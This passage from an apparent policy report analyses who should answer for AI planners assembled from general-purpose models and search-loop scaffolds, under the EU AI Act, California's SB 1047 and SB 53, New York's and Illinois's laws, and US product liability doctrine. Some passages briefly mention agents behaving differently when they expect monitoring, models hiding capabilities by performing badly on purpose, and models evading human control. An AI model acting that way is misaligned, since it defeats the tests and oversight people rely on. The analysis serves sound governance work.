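Case 1 could involve suppliers besides the model developer. The company might license a cost-forecasting program to score the options and use a library of published code to run the search. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. These suppliers include those that provide models, tools, services, components and processes. The AI Office may recommend voluntary standard terms for some of these contracts.

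These rules apply only if the finished product is high-risk, so they do not cover the steel-purchasing product. The parties decide the details themselves, and the article does not require a supplier to monitor what customers build or to refuse a sale.

The requirement for a written agreement exempts those who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. If somebody put the LLM+P combination of GPT-4 and Fast Downward into a high-risk product, the supplier of GPT-4 would need an agreement with the product's provider, but the makers of Fast Downward would not, as long as they had published the program under such a licence. The exemption makes sense for volunteers who cannot know who uses their code, but the same exemption in a restriction on planning systems would cover the component that searches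 for the plan.

The rule is also awkward for downloadable models. Their developers remain bound even under an open-source licence, but it is hard to see how they could make a written agreement with someone who downloads a model anonymously.

The status of API providers that run another company's model is unclear. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to a repository remains its provider, and the host does not take over that role. A company that only runs the model for customers probably does not become its provider either. Its main duty under Article 25 would then be the written agreement, which is required only for high-risk products.

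### The one-third threshold

A company that retrains somebody else's model can become the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

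If the original training took 6 × 10^25 calculations, the threshold for a modification is 2 × 10^25. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of the threshold in the Act or the guidelines, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The new provider's documentation only has to cover the modification. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model to this extent must also meet the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may be large enough at present and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking.

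A scaffold uses no training compute because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The guidelines define training compute for ordinary models as the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. For systemic-risk models, it also includes other work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as generating training data. The guidelines do not discuss scaffolds, but a scaffold added later does not seem to fit either definition, so the training compute of the company in Case 1 remains zero however well its product plans. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, similarly uses a company that puts a model into a customer chatbot as an example of integration without material modification.

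Counting the scaffold's inference compute would hardly change this. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and each call processes 500 tokens (words or parts of words). By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two calculations per parameter for each token, so the 260 calls would take about 2.6 × 10^16 calculations. The company would have to produce around 128 million five-step plans to reach a third of 10^25. A legislator who wants to cover scaffolds therefore needs a different kind of test.

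A scaffold probably doesn't meet the underlying test of a significant change, because the guidelines refer to a change in the *model*. Tree of Thoughts significantly improved GPT-4's results on the Game of 24, but GPT-4 itself stayed the same. Someone could still argue that such a gain meets the test, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

The argument is stronger when a company retrains the model. A company might take a downloadable model that has passed a model test and turn it into a planner by training it to reason at length, using 5% of the original compute. That is far below the one-third threshold, but the training has changed the model's parameters and perhaps its capabilities, so the Commission could reasonably find a significant change. A planning restriction could avoid this uncertainty by requiring anyone who retrains a compliant model to repeat the test, however much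 compute they used.

For the original developer, however, the guidelines count any later development as part of the same model's life, so the developer's duties continue no matter how little compute it uses. If a customer retrains a model through an API, it may be unclear whether the customer or the company running the API modified it. The Commission suggests that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor, in which case the company running the API would often count as the modifier.

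### Article 5 as a pattern for a restriction

Article 5 lists the practices the Act prohibits outright, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Most of these prohibitions cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A planning restriction that covered the same three acts would apply to the company in Case 1 as supplier and to its customers as users, so neither could escape responsibility by blaming the other.

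In its answer on agents, the Commission adds that complying with the bans on manipulation and exploitation may require safeguards in an agent's design and development. A ban that covers only supply and use can therefore influence how companies build their products.

The 2026 amendments added a prohibition that is more useful for the problem of assembly. It concerns systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises it as a ban on placing a system on the market to generate such material, placing one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, or using one to generate it. A supplier that fails to take reasonable precautions can thus break the law without intending the result.

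Adapted to planning, this would forbid supplying a system as a planner, supplying a system without reasonable measures to stop others from using it as a planner, and using a system as a planner. The company in Case 1 would break the first rule. The second could also cover an organisation that sold an easily adapted system without intending it to plan.

This pattern is weak when applied to planners because the prohibition concerns AI systems, and the developer in Case 1 supplied a model. To bind model developers, a legislator would have to extend the duty of precaution to models explicitly.

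Reasonable measures are also much harder to identify for a planner than for an image generator. An image generator produces the forbidden result in a single output, so its supplier can check each image before releasing it. A planner may produce its result from 260 harmless answers, so a filter that checks one answer at a time has nothing to block. Checking the whole series requires access to the requests, which an API provider may have but the developer of a downloaded model does not.

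Article 5 also doesn't forbid development. The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Internal use can still count as supply if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. But a developer that trained a dangerous planner and only experimented with it could stay outside a rule that covers only supply and use. The *Science* article on long-term planning agents proposes forbidding developers to build them at all, so a law based on it could not simply copy Article 5.

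### Private users

The private user in Case 2 is not a deployer because the Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, excludes use for personal activity. Article 2(10) also exempts individuals from deployers' duties when their use is purely personal. A freelance buyer who ran the same script for a paying client would be a deployer.

The exemption for personal activity does not appear in the definition of a provider, and the user in Case 2 also wrote the system. A provider can be an individual, and putting a system into service includes starting to use it oneself. Read literally, the Act may therefore make the user a provider. This has little effect today, because a private purchasing script is neither high-risk nor designed to interact with other people. If a planning restriction reused these definitions, the same person could be exempt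 for using the script but in breach for putting it into service. A legislator would need to decide whether private planners are dangerous enough to regulate and make both definitions match that decision.

Sharing the script creates another gap. Under the Act, a person places something on the market only if they supply it in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes the script for free, with no business behind it, probably isn't doing that. Thousands of people could then download it and run it privately, each with the same exemption from deployers' duties.

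### Which rules apply now

The high-risk rules, including Article 25, do not apply yet. The table gives the main dates from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the Commission's guidance on models.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
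| 2 August 2026 | Most of Article 50, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The prohibition added to Article 5 in 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Model providers' duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the eight listed fields |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Fines for model providers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. High-risk systems in service before the new dates will generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. A planning restriction with a similar transition would exempt existing planners until their owners significantly changed the design.

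*Article 96*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the AI Office was still developing both. The Commission does not appear to have published either by early October 2026. Companies therefore lack official answers to several questions that matter for scaffolds, such as how clearly a supplier must rule out a high-risk use, or when adding a search loop counts as a substantial modification.

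### Cases 1 and 2 under the Act

The table shows how the Act applies to the steel-purchasing product and the private script, assuming that the model is general-purpose and that neither planner is high-risk. Other laws, including product liability law, cover claims for compensation.

| Case and party | Role under the Act | Main duty | Gap for a planning restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Model developer** | Model provider | Document the model, inform the company, follow copyright rules; manage risks if it is a systemic-risk model | No duty to approve or inspect the finished product |
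| **1. Separate API provider** | Probably only a supplier of a service | None specific to this product | No duty to look for planning in the requests |
| **1. Company** | System provider under Article 3 | Obey Article 5; disclose the AI where Article 50 applies | No duty arises from adding a planning scaffold |
| **1. Customers** | Deployers | Obey Article 5; few other duties for this use | They need not know that the product plans |
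| **2. Model developer** | Model provider | The same model duties as in Case 1 | No way to see what a user does with a downloaded copy |
| **2. Separate API provider, if any** | Probably only a supplier of a service | None specific to the script | No duty to act on a suspicious pattern |
| **2. Private user** | Exempt as a deployer; arguably a system provider | Almost none in practice | Can build and run a planner without telling anyone |

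Once the later rules apply, a high-risk purpose would add considerably to the duties in Case 1. The company would have to assess and document the whole product, including the scaffold. The developer and any separate API provider would need written agreements with the company. The customers would have to assign competent people to oversee the product. The company would also have to address any risks that the planning created, but it would not have to justify its use of planning as such.

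The company can also complain to the AI Office if the developer withholds the required documentation. This right is of limited use if the company wants to know whether a model will become a planner inside its particular scaffold. The documentation covers the model's general abilities, its limits and how to integrate it, and the developer may never have tried anything like that scaffold.

In Case 2, if the script runs on a downloaded model, only the model's developer has substantial duties. If the model is also open-source, earns its developer no money and falls below the systemic-risk level, most of the documentation duties do not apply. The developer then mainly has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, neither of which concerns planning.

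## The case for making the model developer answer

When a private user runs a planning script on a downloaded model, as in Case 2, the model's developer may be the only party a regulator can find. This is one practical reason to make developers answer for planners that other people build with their models. Supporters add that developers are few, know their models best, and can test scaffolds on a model before anyone else has access to it.

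### One fix instead of thousands

The EU's safety code for the most advanced models was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have its duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A regulator could inspect that many companies one by one, but not every business and hobbyist able to write a short planning loop.

The AI governance non-profit The Future Society examined the question in *Ahead of the Curve*, a 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet on agents under the AI Act. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about the draft report, Staes-Polet (2025) said that model providers bear a particular responsibility because of their resources and technical expertise. He argued that they must also think about agents that other people build. His example was AutoGPT, an open-source program that runs a language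 model in a loop, and he said that the companies whose models it uses also need to be held liable. He assigned duties to the makers and users of agents as well.

Gardhouse and colleagues extend the report's analysis and add an argument about efficiency. They say a developer can stop a model from generating prohibited content more reliably than many agent builders can by each adding overlapping safeguards. They also point to US experience with software suppliers that shifted risk management onto their users, an approach that works badly when users have little practical control.

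Suppose 1,000 assemblers each have an independent 99% chance of installing a safeguard correctly. On average ten will fail, and the chance that all succeed is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the developer installs the safeguard once with the same reliability, the chance of no failure is 99%. But if the developer fails, all 1,000 products are exposed, so the average number of exposed products is still ten. A single fix by the developer therefore helps most if one dangerous planner would be enough to cause a disaster, as Cohen fears, and less if the harm grows with the number of faulty products.

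The calculation assumes that a safeguard inside the model works. That is doubtful for planning, because the 260-call scaffold makes only ordinary requests. The developer's advantage in testing is a more convincing argument. The developer can run the model at full strength, without the limits customers face, and see how different scaffolds change its behavior.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them for serious risks in general. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models and infrastructure secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out procedures for meeting these obligations. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that developers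 who follow this voluntary Code are presumed to comply with the Act, while others may comply in other ways.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits this chapter to providers of systemic-risk models and excludes AI systems. Scaffolds matter under the Code because they affect how a developer must test its model. Each developer must look for systemic risks that the model's capabilities could create, and must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control is closest to the concern behind a planning restriction. The developer must evaluate how the model behaves inside larger systems with tools or scaffolding. It might, for example, give the model single requests and also run it as an agent that takes a series of actions towards a goal.

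According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the practices of eight AI companies, Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires evaluators to run these tests with state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. The methods must match both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. Evaluators can vary the scaffold, tools, prompts and compute the model uses while answering, and can also train it further (fine-tuning).

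For the steel-purchasing product in Case 1, this standard would call for testing the model in a loop like the company's own, not just asking it to write a purchasing plan in one go. This would be an early version of the system test, so the developer could flag a model before release even if it passes the bare model test.

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It compares the model with risk tiers linked to capabilities and adds a safety margin for uncertainty and future improvements. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so, the developer must restrict the release or hold the model back, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Safeguards can include filtering the training data, further training, limits on access and a gradual release.

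Under this procedure, a developer could find that its model plans very well in a loop and still release it if it judged the resulting risk acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that AI companies' extensive discretion could weaken the constraints on agents.

### SB 1047 and models "combined with other software"

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that dealt more directly with combining components, but the governor vetoed it. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. It also covered their "derivatives", which included any copy of such a model "combined with other software".

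If the purchasing company in Case 1 ran its own copy of a covered model, the scaffold and the model together would have been a derivative. This is less certain if the company only sent requests to an API provider, because the developer could argue that nobody had combined the company's software with a copy of the model.

The developer would have had duties at two stages. Before training, it would have had to write a safety protocol with tests for the model and its derivatives, and explain how the tests assessed later modifications, expressly including giving the model tools and integrating it into other software. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill, lists the duties that would have applied before release. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards against critical harm and to ensure that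 a derivative's actions could be traced to that derivative. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm.

Critical harm meant a catastrophe, such as an AI system acting with limited human oversight, doing something that would be a serious crime for a person, and causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A planner that only overspent on steel would have fallen far short of this.

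The bill also contained an exclusion for combined systems. The developer was not responsible if its model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause or enable the harm. The definitions do not explain what counts as a material contribution. In the steel example, the model proposes and scores all 130 candidates, so its developer could hardly rely on the exclusion. The developer would have a much better argument if a conventional planning program made every decision and the model only wrote the email placing the order.

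A developer might also argue that its contribution was immaterial because the assembler could have used a rival's model. A legislator who borrows the clause for a planning restriction should expressly rule out this argument.

Under SB 1047, responsibility could pass to someone else only through fine-tuning, which meant adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, at a cost of over $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. An assembler who left the weights alone did not become a developer, however elaborate the scaffold, and the original developer's duties continued to cover the combination.

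### The laws that California, New York and Illinois adopted

California's governor then signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of that law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's law as now closer to California's, and Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, signed in July 2026. All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and reserve most of their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

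AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

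The new laws keep SB 1047's exclusion in a shorter form. Harm from a model combined with other software counts only if the model materially contributed to it. The same wording appears in the New York State Senate's bill (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three also define deployment to include making a model available for combination with other software. A developer therefore cannot leave a risk out of its assessment merely because someone else will supply the scaffold.

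The table draws partly on *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Separate category for modified or combined copies | Yes | No | No | No |
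| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Every year | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

For a planning restriction, the most important difference is that the law does not ban release. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but they largely decide what it requires of them. The list of topics that a framework must address does not mention scaffolds. The penalties are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

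None of the three laws gives the purchasing company in Case 1 any duties, because they define a frontier developer as someone who trains a model. If a planning restriction copied this structure, a regulator would learn something about the risks developers had considered, but would have no power over the party that built the planner.

### Scaffolds that nobody has written yet

A developer cannot test its model in a scaffold that does not exist yet, so whether the duty is fair depends on how much a careful test before release would miss. No published study appears to compare developers' pre-release results with the best results outsiders later got from the same models. Scaffold experiments give some indication, but most compare two set-ups at one time rather than a developer's forecast with later results.

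The results of these experiments also differ widely. Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's success rate on one puzzle by 70 percentage points in the year of the model's release, while the scaffold of Huang and colleagues brought no overall gain for most of the small models they tested. The Code's safety margin is supposed to allow for such surprises, but no single margin would suit both results. A 70-point allowance would block many harmless models, and an allowance of zero would not have covered the gain from Tree of Thoughts.

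Even so, a developer could have foreseen a scaffold like Tree of Thoughts, and might have found much of the gain by trying the obvious combinations of a model and a search method. A developer can foresee types of scaffold, such as search loops and long-term memory, without foreseeing the details of each program. Developers can also know things about their models that outside examiners do not. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of games by changing two settings, which suggests that the developer is well placed to find a model's best performance.

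Tests can also mislead. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. Cohen distrusts safety tests for a similar reason, but he is concerned with whether a system would try to escape human control. A planning restriction requires the examiner to find out only whether the system *can* plan, which is an easier question. A model could still hide its ability by performing badly on purpose, so the examiner would need some protection against deception.

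### After the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over the copies. SB 1047's shutdown rules took account of this by requiring a developer to be able to stop every copy and derivative it controlled, but not those on other people's computers. The ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks had no such limit, so it also covered derivatives that the developer would never control.

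A planning restriction could divide the duty in the same way. The developer in Case 2 would have to consider private planning scripts before publishing the weights, but would not have to find and disable them afterwards. The duty would still apply to an open release, although the developer would have to do most of the work before releasing the model.

A developer's original test of a model matters much more if it publishes the weights. If someone invents a better scaffold a year later, a developer that still runs the model itself can change it or limit access, but one that has published the weights can do little except warn people. Its tests must also allow for users removing the safeguards, which SB 1047 listed among the modifications to consider.

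The same rule would in practice be stricter for open models than for hosted ones. Critics could fairly object that the rule favours large companies with their own servers and reduces the number of models that independent researchers can study. A supporter could answer that open models warrant stricter treatment because nobody can recall a model once it is published. This answer seems convincing for models that could become part of a catastrophic planner, but much less so for weaker ones.

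### Would the duty ban capable models?

SB 1047 tied the developer's duty to critical harm. A developer could have released a model that planned well inside a scaffold, unless the model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A planning restriction might instead forbid developers to supply any model that others can turn into a planner. That rule would outlaw nearly all useful models, because someone assembling a planner needs little more than a model that can suggest actions and rate them.

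An absolute duty would therefore come close to banning capable general-purpose models. Some supporters of a planning restriction might accept that result, but the duty would go well beyond Cohen's proposal because it would also cover the human-imitating models he would exempt.

A legislator can avoid this result by applying the duty only where the finished planner would be capable enough to fall under the restriction. The developer of a modest model could then ignore the possibility that someone will use it to plan steel purchases. The developers of the strongest models would still have a duty they may be unable to fulfil, because they cannot guarantee what every future assembler will do.

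### A duty limited to foreseeable combinations

The more workable proposal would make developers answer only for combinations they could reasonably have foreseen. Existing texts use similar standards. SB 1047 required reasonable care, the later state laws refer to foreseeable risk, and the Code requires tests that match the model's expected use.

For planning, the duty could begin with a regulator's list of standard scaffolds. The list might include a search loop, a long-term memory, the ability to write and run code, a conventional planning program, and a second model that scores the first one's suggestions. The developer would test the model with each scaffold and some combinations, on a budget that an assembler could realistically afford. If any of these tests produced a planner above the capability level set by the restriction, the developer would have to limit access to the model or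 withhold it, unless it could show that another safeguard worked.

Developers could prepare their models for the scaffolds on a fixed list and ignore everything else. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring some open-ended testing, as the Code does, and by adding new techniques to the list as researchers publish them. SB 1047 would have made developers re-evaluate their safeguards every year, and a yearly interval may also suit repeat tests on models that a developer still controls.

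The standard should also depend on what a careful developer would have found, rather than what the actual developer knew. Otherwise a company that ran thorough tests and discovered a danger would have to act on it, while a less careful competitor could plead ignorance. This would penalize the testing that the duty is meant to encourage.

Under this standard, the developer would have to prepare for Cases 1 and 2, since both use an ordinary search loop. It would answer for failing to test such a loop or for ignoring the result, but not for each order the planner placed. Case 3 is different because the planning depends on how three organisations' systems interact. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code recognises risks that arise only from interactions between agents, but leaves open whether model providers have any responsibility for them.

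The limit also excuses the developer when an assembler invents a new kind of scaffold. That is fair to the developer, but if a restriction relied on developers alone, nobody would be responsible for the most original planners, which nobody has tested.

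## The case for making whoever assembles the planner answer

Even when no developer could have foreseen a planner, its assembler knows that it exists. The assembler also turns lawful components into something the restriction forbids. Before the company in Case 1 wrote its scaffold, there was only a compliant model and some ordinary sorting code. The company decided to look five actions ahead, compare 130 candidates and let the product place orders.

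The company can also reverse those decisions. With small changes to its own code, it could shorten the search to one step, set a spending limit or make a manager approve each order. The model's developer cannot make these changes. Reed and colleagues cite the view that accountability requires one party to have both knowledge and control at the same time. The company has both knowledge and control of the loop.

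Whoever assembles the planner also couldn't escape liability just by arguing that it acted autonomously. California's AB 316 denies that defense to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, according to Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents.

The argument is weaker for the goal, because the company wrote the loop but a factory manager enters the production target. Reed and colleagues distinguish choosing a goal, which only the human user does, from choosing the means, which the user leaves to the AI. It would be reasonable to hold the company responsible for supplying the search loop and the customer responsible for the goals entered into it.

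Sometimes the assembler is also the developer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on UK regulation, notes that frontier AI companies are also building agents from the ground up. A duty on assemblers would cover those companies too.

### Oversight at the orchestration layer

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) call for oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, the part of a system that coordinates models, tools and other agents. This layer breaks a large task into smaller ones, assigns them, keeps a shared memory, has results checked and pauses for human approval. The scaffold in Case 1 is a simple orchestration layer that assigns every subtask to one model.

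Hacker and Holweg classify agents as systems rather than models because a scaffold leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They conclude from this that tests of separate components cannot show how an agent will behave, so examiners have to test it in the setting where it will operate. This supports a system test for planners, and in Case 1 the developer doesn't have the finished system to test.

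Hacker and Holweg also consider a new rule, an "Article 25 for agents". Whoever built a general-purpose model into a widely reusable "base agent" would become its provider, with duties similar to a model developer's. These would cover safe use of tools, limits on autonomy and the consequences of long chains of actions. One of their examples is an agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops worldwide. This use is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the underlying model might be too small to count as a systemic-risk model, so whoever assembled the agent could have few duties today.

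They are more cautious than their call for a shift suggests. They don't see reform as very urgent and consider the base agent a largely theoretical category for now. New duties would be expensive for small companies, and cybersecurity and liability laws already cover some of the risk. Their strongest objection is that an agent typically uses its model's capabilities rather than creating new ones, and that the model's developer already has duties.

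That objection is unconvincing for models that plan poorly without a loop. GPT-4 did so much better inside Tree of Thoughts that it would be odd to attribute the whole result to the model. The objection is stronger for recent models that plan well without a scaffold.

The case for a base-agent rule also depends on scale. Hacker and Holweg take an argument for regulating developers, that one fix at the source protects many people, and apply it to assemblers. The argument supports regulating a company whose planning product runs in a thousand factories, but not the user in Case 2, because making one private script safer protects hardly anyone else.

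### Three options for downstream developers

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examine the question more broadly in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another organisation's model by further training, scaffolding or other techniques. This includes the company in Case 1 and the user in Case 2. They compare three policies, which a government could combine.

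| Policy | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers directly | The regulator can act against whoever made a risky change | The rules cover a large, varied group, often with limited knowledge of the model |
| Make the original developer manage the risk | The rules cover few companies and build on what several already do | The regulator may have no power over the person who made the change, and developers may forbid harmless changes |
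| Rely on liability law and voluntary guidance | No new regulatory regime is necessary | Liability follows only after harm, and nobody has to follow the guidance |

The main difficulty with the first policy is the number of downstream developers. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. By contrast, the EU's safety code covers only a handful of developers.

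Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers. They would add direct duties for some downstream developers if modified models continued to cause enough harm. In March 2025, they found surprisingly few verifiable examples of such harm.

They also point out that if the law regulates only the original developer, that developer could set up a subsidiary to make the changes it is forbidden to make itself. Under a planning restriction, for example, a developer could release a compliant model and have its subsidiary add the search loop. A duty on whoever assembles the planner would cover the subsidiary, and the law could also hold the parent company responsible.

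To keep the group small, Williams and colleagues suggest a test with three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. If so, did the downstream developer knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards?
3. If not, did the downstream developer have another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk?

If the answers to the first question and either of the others were yes, the downstream developer would have to register with the authorities and show that the risk remained acceptable or that the developer had taken effective measures against it.

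This test would need changes to work for planners. If the restriction covered only models that are themselves planners, everyone who started from a compliant model would escape responsibility under the first question, which is the problem a legislator wants to solve. The first question should therefore refer to the model's general capability. The second would rarely matter, because adding a search loop can leave every safeguard in place.

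The third question is more useful. Williams and colleagues suggest that an explicit warning from the original developer is one sign of unacceptable risk. If the developer had tested its model in a search loop and published a warning, an assembler who built such a loop anyway could hardly claim ignorance.

Another of their suggested signs is heavy use of compute, but this would miss a scaffold, which involves no training. They also list a rise in inference cost as a possible criterion. This would detect a product that makes 260 calls where a plain answer takes one, but any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. The company could also make fewer calls by combining its requests, so a regulator would do better to count the text processed than the calls.

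Aviation offers a model for the duty. Anyone who makes a major change to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which requires evidence that the whole aircraft remains safe with the new part. Minor changes need less scrutiny, and a fundamental redesign may need an entirely new certificate. For an AI product, adding a tool that looks up steel prices might count as a minor change, and adding a search loop might count as a major one.

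### The component-parts doctrine

US product liability law already has a rule for companies that supply parts. The American Law Institute, which summarises US case law for judges and lawyers, set out the rule in 1998 in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A commercial supplier of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
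- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A supplier is therefore not liable if its part is sound and it did not help design the finished product. The *Restatement* reasons that suppliers would otherwise have to check the designs of products they did not help develop. It gives the example of a truck chassis, which one buyer may turn into a cement mixer and another into a garbage truck. The maker of the chassis is ordinarily not liable for leaving out a safety feature that only one of those vehicles needs.

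Substantial participation means more than ordinary customer service. A supplier can make a part to the buyer's specifications or give technical advice about it without becoming liable for the whole product. In Case 1, the model's developer would probably avoid liability if it only answered questions about its API. It would be more likely to be liable if its engineers helped the company decide how many options to compare or wrote the prompts that score them. The outcome is less clear if the developer published a ready-made planning kit, because the kit would shape many products that the developer didn't work on individually.

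A general-purpose model, like a chassis, has many possible uses. But the model in Case 1 proposes and scores every candidate, while a chassis has no part in choosing where the truck goes. A chassis maker has also usually finished its work by the time of sale, whereas a developer that hosts its own model takes part in each of the 260 calls and can change the model at any time.

A defect in the model would also be hard to define. A model that gives sensible suggestions and accurate scores is working as intended, even if those qualities make it useful in a planner. Its developer would nearly always escape liability unless a legislature defined being easy to turn into a planner as a defect. US courts also have not settled whether software counts as a product.

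What a component's maker knows can change who must answer. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), which concerned ship equipment that needed asbestos parts made by other companies, the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer in maritime cases must warn users if its product requires the added part, it knows or should know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to think that users will realise this. A language model doesn't require a search loop, so the rule would not apply directly. But it would be reasonable to expect a similar warning from a developer whose own tests had shown that its model becomes dangerous in a loop.

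The doctrine concerns compensation for harm, while a planning restriction would forbid some planners before they harmed anyone. The doctrine is still a good reason to make the assembler primarily responsible, but it gives less support for excusing a developer that keeps running the model or knows about a dangerous combination.

### What a company can know and afford

The purchasing company can read its own scaffold and test the finished product, but it cannot inspect the model's training. Williams and colleagues warn that downstream developers may weaken a model's safeguards without realising it, and may be unable to repair them through an API. Hacker and Holweg describe a similar problem under the AI Act, where a company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system may have to account for training data that only the model's developer has seen. Legislators removed model developers from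 the duty to cooperate during the final negotiations, and Hacker and Holweg want to extend it to them. The 2026 amendment to Article 25 did not fully solve this problem for companies that build on a bare model.

Missing information would be less of an obstacle under a restriction on planning. The company can find out whether its product does any planning mainly by examining its own software. But it needs the developer's help to find out whether the planner is capable enough to fall under the ban, especially if the threshold depends on training compute. A developer could also push the product over the threshold by updating a hosted model, even if the company hadn't changed its own code. A duty on the assembler would therefore be fair only if developers had to disclose the relevant figures and give notice of major updates.

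Cost is a more serious problem for small firms. Nannini and colleagues count at least nine EU instruments that companies building or selling agents need to consider, including the AI Act and rules on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. Williams and colleagues expect that some small companies would leave the market if compliance became too expensive, and that others would ignore the rules if they thought enforcement unlikely.

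Williams and colleagues consider company size a poor guide to risk, which is a reason not to exempt small firms, even though an exemption would be simple. A three-person company can rent access to the same model as a multinational. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise warn that laws limited to large developers may miss highly capable agents from smaller organisations.

A better approach would be to let small companies rely on the developer's safety work. Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer could comply by staying within the original developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Suppose the developer had shown that its model was safe in loops of up to three steps with no ability to spend money. A company that stayed within those limits would only have to document this. The purchasing company, whose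 product runs for five steps and has a tool for placing orders, would have to test the product itself or pay someone else to test it.

This arrangement would give developers considerable power. A developer that sold its own purchasing product could set very narrow limits for competing products. The regulator would need authority to review those limits, or at least to accept an assembler's evidence that a wider limit was safe.

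### Private users

The user in Case 2 knows that the script compares options and chooses one, but may know little about the model's weaknesses and nothing about the law. Many other users know less, and someone who types a question into a commercial assistant may not know that it searches through plans before answering.

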